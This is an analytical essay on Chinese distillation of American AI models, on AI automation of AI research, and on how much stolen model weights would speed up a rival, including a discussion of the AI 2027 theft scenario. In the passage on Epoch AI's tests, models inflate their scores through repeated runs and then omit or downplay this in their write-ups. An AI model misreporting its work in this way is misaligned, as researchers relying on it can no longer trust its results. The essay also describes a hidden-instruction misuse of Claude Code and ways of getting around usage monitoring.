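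It would also credit distillation with the results of China's own engineering. Fedasiuk argues that R1's gain in efficiency came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method of running many agents together. On this view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that training on a frontier model's outputs is a very efficient way to start a student off in reasoning, but thinks these outputs are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert adds a technical reason. In large-scale reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes to generating attempts, and the student has to generate these itself rather than use another model's.

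A third source of progress is research that anyone can learn from. Epoch AI notes that several developers built reasoning models within months of seeing o1, sometimes with several times less computing. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so they didn't have to spend as much money on approaches that didn't. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, with no chatbot answers to distil. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out how to copy it. By its measure, open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. Distillation probably speeds up this copying, but the AlphaFold case shows that it can happen without distillation.

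The gap may also be slightly wider than benchmarks suggest. Lambert says Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

CNAS makes the best case that distillation matters a great deal. It argues that these capable companies, in a fiercely competitive market, would be very unlikely to invest so much in distillation if it didn't pay. CNAS also notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is small, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. This seems right, and it is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs. But distillation is cheap compared with the alternatives, so it could pay for itself many times over and still account for a minority of the companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a Chinese data industry will grow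 if companies need one, and that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones like ByteDance and Xiaomi that have their own data.

### What a gap of months says about distillation's limit

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. A rival with a fraction of the leader's computing power would probably be behind with or without distillation, so this persistent gap can't show how much the limits of distillation keep it from overtaking the leader.

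Delay alone would also produce a gap of several months. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter lasted about six weeks. If training and testing took another three months, even a perfect copy would appear about four and a half months after the model it copied. The shortest gap Epoch AI has recorded is four months. A rival can shorten the delay by fine-tuning a model it has already pre-trained. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that companies start collecting outputs soon after a release.

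Chinese models have kept improving, which suggests that the limit on distilled models rises with each American release rather than staying fixed well below the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores about 152 on the index, and Kimi K3 passed that seven months later with 158. This doesn't prove that a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from, because Moonshot had newer models to learn from by then.

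A better test would be an American model that Chinese companies can't query. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models and has seen no attempts to distil them. 80,000 Hours nonetheless expects China to match Claude Mythos, the first of them, within months. If China does so after the usual lag, access to the leading model can't be essential, though weaker public models such as Fable and Opus could still have helped. If the lag grows, distillation probably contributed more to China's progress than Beren and Fedasiuk think.

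The measured gap leaves out internal models. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it. A rival seven months behind the public frontier is then ten months behind the model the developer's researchers are using. Better distillation could shorten the seven months but not the other three, while a thief who copied the internal weights could eliminate all ten at once.

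## How far AI models can already carry out AI research

An internal model is most worth copying if it can help build its successor. As of late 2026, AI models write most of the code at some leading AI companies and run many of the experiments. They are much worse at deciding which experiments are worth running and at noticing when an idea has failed. Estimates of their effect on the speed of a company's progress range from no significant change to almost doubling it.

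### The jobs in AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks that researchers at a frontier AI company do. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The tasks fall into six groups: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Epoch AI also rates, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far current models automate each task. At level 3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

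OpenAI has measured how often its coding agents complete research work on their own. The table combines rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, with rates from two press accounts of it: Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

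| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating results | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates would probably be lower across all research work. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

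The table doesn't cover choosing ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. When OpenAI asked its staff where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, the post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ones. Some pre-training researchers had worked out ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another claimed to be better than the models at picking ideas, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

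Agents also do badly at building environments, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A model in training will exploit any mistake in how these tasks are scored. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the task can run without crashing while it teaches the model the wrong thing.

Large training runs are partly automated. Agents are good at watching a run for faults and much less reliable at starting one. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Sol worked from "a fairly underspecified prompt", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but it left the work out of the models' 81-page system card, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does state that none of the new models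 reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### What AI companies report about their own work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with working without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that programmers can overestimate such gains.

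Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The models' gains depend on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world speed-ups.

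In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it could when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

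Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, scored 51%. However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

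Anthropic has since started tracking automation with Epoch AI's scale. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so for roughly two-thirds of it, Claude did large parts while people made the decisions and put the results together.

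OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, an earlier report than November's, with the same main title) defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents can't do this reliably. By October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents working alone still failed at about two out of three.

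OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily anyway. In October, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. According to the Russian account, the agents' working time for each day a researcher worked rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. But the agents' hours are a poor guide to their value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with the agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, then the agents multiply output per person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. When asked separately about computing power, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's supply.

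Google has a similar amount of AI-written code but reports a smaller effect. AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). But in October its AI lab, Google DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. DeepMind's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

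A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the lab's faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His account differs from DeepMind's October finding, but both could be true if AI speeds up some releases without yet raising the overall trend. For example, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google said long-running agents had helped to evaluate and refine Gemini 3.8 Flash. The October finding deserves more weight because DeepMind based it on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about catching up with rivals. However, the finding may already be out of date.

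The most direct evidence would be a company's models improving faster once AI began to help with research. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR estimated Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of this acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the periods overlap.

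### What outsiders found

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

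On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing method. But it slowed training and seems to have copied older techniques. When Epoch AI counted only the part of the method within the task's scope and compared the two at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's average by about 1.5 points. The models wrote in their working notes that this would inflate their scores, but Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Anyone relying on these models would have to check all their results, which would use up some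 of the time the models save.

Implementing the method was also difficult. Epoch AI gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and neither fully solved it. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no single score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six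 days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

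Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses were close to their own, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the failure. The agents then dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and it finished with nearly two-thirds of its budget for the model unspent. The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, which raised many of the faults the authors later found, but they added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the experiments.

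The experiment covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to compare it with. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The newest models, released since these tests, have similar weaknesses. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own research. Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

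AI models look much more capable on benchmarks. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts it at a month or more for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. But Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's figure for 80% success is about four hours, for Mythos Preview.

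Part of that difference arises because METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from the tasks. A benchmark task usually has a clear goal and an automatic check, but a colleague's request may have neither.

Models also differ in research ability. The AI company Prime Intellect tested several models, without internet access, on a problem with a measurable score. It found large gaps between them at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results, although no model produced a fundamentally new method.

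### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and analysing results take 60 days, and the other 40 are spent deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis eight times as fast, they take 7.5 days. The whole project then takes 47.5 days, making it about 2.1 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, then

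overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, f is 0.6 and s is 8, which gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.075), or 2.1. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 1/(1 − f), or 2.5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A company could therefore do some of its work eight times as fast and still progress less than twice as fast overall. With s at 8, f would need to be only about 0.54 to give METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

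Much of the remaining time goes on experiments, which need chips. Running ten times as many experiments of the same size takes ten times the computing power, and the agents that propose them also use chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but they also had more computing power, as Help Net Security notes. OpenAI expects computing power to become more of a constraint as other obstacles shrink.

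People are another limit. Anthropic says its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that the company has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Some of the extra code also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed for it overstates how much sooner the next model will arrive. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

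The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. When code and analysis take less effort to produce, researchers can use more of them to cut down on experiments, for example by testing an idea on small models first or studying old results more closely. Agents that make training code run faster also free chips for other experiments.

Informed people disagree most about judgement. Anthropic argues that great ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this kind of work well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly argues that much AI research is software engineering. If so, models could do most AI research without having great ideas.

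Some evidence from public contests suggests that AI systems contribute more by executing known strategies well than by doing original research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares human and AI contributions to making AI software faster. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, Muon, a product of original human research, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An AI system beat the best human versions of one low-level chip program by more than 15%, but the experts who had set that task described its strategy as similar to the best human ones and better executed. Both kinds of gain are valuable, but a company that relied only on better execution might run out of improvements to make.

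Kirgis and colleagues' experiment raises a bigger problem for Anthropic's argument. Their agents made mistakes in ordinary decisions, such as whether a dataset was large enough to reject a hypothesis, and incremental research needs that kind of judgement every day. Training may improve it, since the AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' drafts, and a reliable reviewer could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. But both final papers were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those reviewers would recognise a good one.

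### Forecasts

How much AI can speed up research depends most on the last tasks to be automated. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, research would go at most ten times as fast, and at 99% the limit would be 100 times. Forecasters who agree about what models do today can therefore still expect very different speedups.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*. Most of the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected it within three to 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The same article quotes Pichai, Google's chief executive,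 as saying that the company is "pretty far from the end state".

These people may not mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, while Kavukcuoglu uses it for help that Google's models already give. Reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold are easier to check. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google listed Gemini 4 Argon as below its critical levels for both automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that a crossing will be reported by the end of 2027.

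Expectations have changed a lot in three years. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

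Patel changed position largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Those advances are a good reason to expect models to have better ideas, but a weaker reason to expect equally fast progress in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while a new training method may need a long run on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works at full scale.

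## Why holding the weights could speed up a rival's own model training

An AI company that wants AI to help train its next model has three options. It can run its own model, which it may have trained partly on a competitor's answers. It can rent a competitor's released model through an API. Or it can steal a competitor's weights and run the copy itself. The research argument for guarding weights depends on how much more the company would get done with a stolen copy than with the other two options.

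### Three sources of AI research labour

The table assumes that the thief takes an internal model and runs it on chips it controls. It assumes an internal model because that is where a thief gains the most.

| | Own or distilled model | Rented released model | Stolen internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Months behind the best released models | The best on sale | The best that exists, until its developer trains a better one |
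| Access to internal models | No | No | Yes |
| Refusals | The rival decides | The seller decides | The thief can remove them |
| Secrecy of the rival's research | Good | The seller or a middleman can read it | Good |
| Risk of being cut off | None | High | None |
| Whose chips run it | The rival's | The seller's | The rival's |

Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, but that figure leaves out the time models spend in internal use before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) adds about two months to the American lead to account for this time, since Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. A stolen internal model would then be about two months ahead of anything the rival could rent and about nine months ahead of the rival's own models.

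OpenAI's figures for its coding agents give a rough idea of how much those months matter. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose by about 3 percentage points a month. At that rate, a two-month lead means about 7 more successes in every 100 tasks, and a nine-month lead about 30 more. Seven months of data on one company's agents is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, a stolen model seems to offer a rival a much larger advantage over its own model than over a rented one.

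Refusals matter less for AI research than for cyberattacks, but they still got in Moonshot's way when it ran Claude Fable 5 on its in-house programming tasks. A seller can also do something worse than refuse, which is to alter its answers subtly so that the customer gets less out of them. NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to do this when they suspect distillation. A distiller can filter out many bad answers by running tests, but a research team has no such test when it asks a model to interpret an ambiguous experiment, and one wrong reading could set it back weeks.

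A rival also reveals more by using a rented model for research than by distilling it. Distillation can use ordinary mathematics problems, but getting help with research means sending the model unreleased code, training logs and plans. CNAS says a developer can see nearly everything about its API customers, including what they ask, who they are and where they connect from. A rival can hide from the developer by renting the model through a cloud company, and Amazon promises not to pass customers' prompts to the companies that make the models. The grey-market resellers that Chinese customers call transfer stations are riskier. ChinaTalk reports that some of them sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data, so a company that rents Claude this way may be exposing its research plans to domestic competitors.

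A ban hurts a team that rents access to an AI model for its research more than one that distils the model, because the access ends the same day while saved answers stay useful. But the risk is smaller than it sounds. According to the agencies, Chinese companies run software that automatically switches to another route when one is blocked, and a customer who loses Claude can try GPT or Gemini. Cutting such a company off completely would take coordinated action by several developers, cloud companies and resellers.

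### What a rival can already rent

The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software work, including writing, analysing and refining code. They say it also tried to use hidden instructions to make the tool behave like a MiniMax product. ChinaTalk notes that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that programs on its own can help to build its successor. MiniMax was therefore already using an American frontier model in its own development without stealing the weights, and the model ran on chips that MiniMax did not have to supply.

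If MiniMax had stolen the weights of the same released model, its programmers would have received much the same code, and the company would have had to find chips to run the model. So a rival with steady access to a released model would gain almost no speed by stealing its weights, and could even slow down. Anyone who argues that weights matter more has to explain what they provide beyond a subscription.

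Holding the weights could give a rival access to an internal model, but a two-month lead is a small gain. The ability to run many agents at once may matter more. The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A few hundred programmers with one agent each can spread their requests over many accounts, but ten thousand agents running experiments day and night would produce the traffic that the companies are looking for. Renting access therefore works well while people still do most of the rival's research, but gets harder as the rival automates that work.

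A rival that holds the weights can also train the model on its own code, internal documents and records of failed experiments. This makes the model more useful than one that has to process all that material again for each task. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to upload the material. As The Cipher Brief notes, a stolen internal model could also write training data for its successor, without the deliberate faults that a seller might add.

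These advantages matter more to a company that fears losing access to the model. A Chinese developer in late 2026 has good reason to fear this, and every step American companies take against distillation makes a private copy of the weights more attractive.

### The gain depends on what the rival already has

Suppose that AI can do half the work of developing a model. The rival's own model does that half three times as fast as people would, and the stolen model does it ten times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Amdahl's law then gives the speed of the whole project, compared with a company that uses no AI:

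own model: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5

stolen model: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.82

The rival works 1.5 times as fast with its own model as it would with no AI, and 1.82 times as fast with the stolen one. Switching to the stolen model therefore makes the rival about 21% faster. A project that takes 12 months with the rival's own model would take about ten with the stolen one.

The gain can't get much bigger while AI does only half the work. Even if the stolen model did its half instantly, the multiplier would be 2, a third higher than the rival's current multiplier. The share of the work that AI can do matters far more than its speed, as the next table shows using the same speeds of three and ten.

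| Share of work AI can do | Multiplier, own model | Multiplier, stolen model | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 21% |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 111% |
| 99% | 2.94 | 9.17 | 212% |

Stealing the weights doubles the rival's pace only when AI can do about 88% of the work. As AI becomes able to do more of the work, the same theft could go from a nuisance to a disaster within a few years, even if the stolen model speeds up each task by the same amount.

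Stealing the internal model gains a rival even less if it can rent a released one. If the released model did the automatable half of the work eight times as fast as people, the rival would already have a multiplier of 1.78, and stealing the internal model would add about 2%. With 90% of the work automatable, it would add about 12%. The large gains in the table apply to a rival that can't rent a model or doesn't dare to.

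The table understates the gain from theft in one respect, because it assumes that both models can do the same share of the work. A better model may also do jobs that a weaker one can't. If the rival's own model handles half the work at three times human speed, the work as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast. If the stolen model handles 70% at ten times human speed, the work goes 2.7 times as fast, which is 80% faster than with the rival's own model. A stolen model would therefore be most valuable if it could choose experiments and notice when an idea has failed, the jobs that models tested in 2026 did worst.

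Banerjee's example of an internal model that makes research five times as fast needs the same correction. A multiplier of 5 is possible only if AI can do more than 80% of the work. Suppose it can do 90%, and the stolen model does that share nine times as fast as people. The stolen model would then give the thief a multiplier of 5, but if the thief's own model works at three times human speed, the thief already has a multiplier of 2.5. Stealing the weights would therefore make its research twice as fast, not five times. That is still a very large gain, larger than any in the evidence on distillation.

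It is still unclear how much weaker the rival's own model is, though the gap can look tiny on public tests. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best closed American model, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but that Mythos was comfortably ahead elsewhere.

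Small gaps on short tests can become large ones in research, because a long task gives a model many chances to fail. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, while one that is right 97% of the time finishes 22%. Real agents can often repair their mistakes, which reduces the effect. Still, the effect is a good reason not to infer from a small gap on short tests that a stolen model would be only slightly better as a researcher.

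### Automated research without theft

The rival's own model also keeps changing. Z.ai said on 13 September 2026 that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round, or up to $3 billion, on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). MiniMax's researchers say their M2.7 model updated its own memory and built up skills while it ran reinforcement-learning experiments, and that the results fed back into its learning. CNAS notes MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was the company's first model to help with its own training. In August, DeepSeek developed a harness that lets models work through long tasks with less supervision.

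Four days after Z.ai's announcement, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement. In the first stage, a model carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses among possible improvements, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods of improvement. The researchers expect software engineering to move through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and they give no dates. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

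Announcements like these are weak evidence of results, because MiniMax and Z.ai both want investors and customers, and neither has shown how much faster its research goes. But they do show that a rival can use AI in its research without stealing a model. If the programmes work, the rival's own models will already speed up its research, and a stolen model will add less.

A working self-training system would also make a stolen model easier to use. A company that had one could load the stolen weights into it and start, while a company that had never automated its research would have to build the harness, practice environments and checks before an automated researcher could do much. The developers who least need a stolen model may therefore be the best prepared to benefit from it, so it is hard to say whether Chinese progress raises or lowers the value of American weights. I expect it lowers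 their value if the American model is only slightly more capable, but a stolen model that could do new kinds of work would be worth more to a prepared thief.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It uses a research multiplier to express how much AI speeds up progress in algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time that experiments take.

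| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, internal only | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, internal only | 4 |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. But Chinese intelligence thinks it may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will improve faster than its models. They wait, and their spies copy Agent-2 in February 2027. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent also steals Agent-2, at a time when the company is more than six months behind.

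A multiplier of 3 would make AI as a whole advance about twice as fast as it would without AI's help, because Agent-2 speeds up only algorithmic progress. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so the total multiplier would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5, or 2. If I assume that DeepCent's own models had already given it an algorithmic multiplier of 1.5, its total would have been 1.25 before the theft, and the stolen model would raise that by 60%.

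DeepCent's advantage also shrinks quickly, because its engineers need about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and by then OpenBrain has Agent-3. DeepCent is still much better off than when it was six months behind, but it has OpenBrain's current model for only a few weeks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multiplier of 4 for Agent-3 an uncertain best guess, and the other multipliers are guesses too. The scenario's logic is more useful than its numbers. In it, the thief waits for an internal model, uses it as a research workforce, and starts to fall behind again as soon as the leader trains the next one. The scenario also depends on an assumption about chips that is very generous to China.

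### How many copies the chips allow

When DeepCent steals Agent-2, it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power because the Chinese government has spent months concentrating chips in one place. Real Chinese developers have far less. 80,000 Hours cites a 16 to 1 ratio between the United States and China, which comes from the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk describes the ratio more narrowly, as a comparison of the computing power available to the top American AI companies and to Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

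Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025. A rival with a sixteenth of that would have about 106,000. If it used a quarter of them, about 26,500, to run a stolen model, and each copy ran on 32 chips, as Kimi K3 did in Hyperstack's test, it could run about 830 copies. If each copy handled ten long tasks at once, the rival would have about 8,300 agents.

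The stolen model might well be bigger than K3. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Agent-3 to be about as demanding to run as a model with 10 trillion parameters, 3.6 times as many as K3. The same chips would then hold about 230 copies and run 2,300 agents. These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, since they depend on the chips' memory, the software and the length of the tasks. But even 2,300 agents would amount to a large research staff working around the clock, so a shortage of chips would not make a stolen model useless.

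The agents' experiments also need chips, which is the bigger problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and about 25% for experiments. DeepCent, with half as much computing power, could run as many copies with 12% of its own. A rival with a sixteenth of OpenBrain's computing power would need 96%, leaving almost nothing for experiments.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a dispute over how much a shortage of computing power would limit this speed-up. The AI 2027 team argues that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of recent progress came from such efficiency gains. Sceptics answer that finding those gains takes experiments, which themselves need computing power. Both points seem right to me, and together they suggest that a thief with few chips would get a real speed-up from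 the weights, but a smaller one than their developer got. The thief would also be speeding up from a slower pace. If a company progresses at half the leader's rate without AI, doubling its speed only brings it to the rate the leader would have had without AI.

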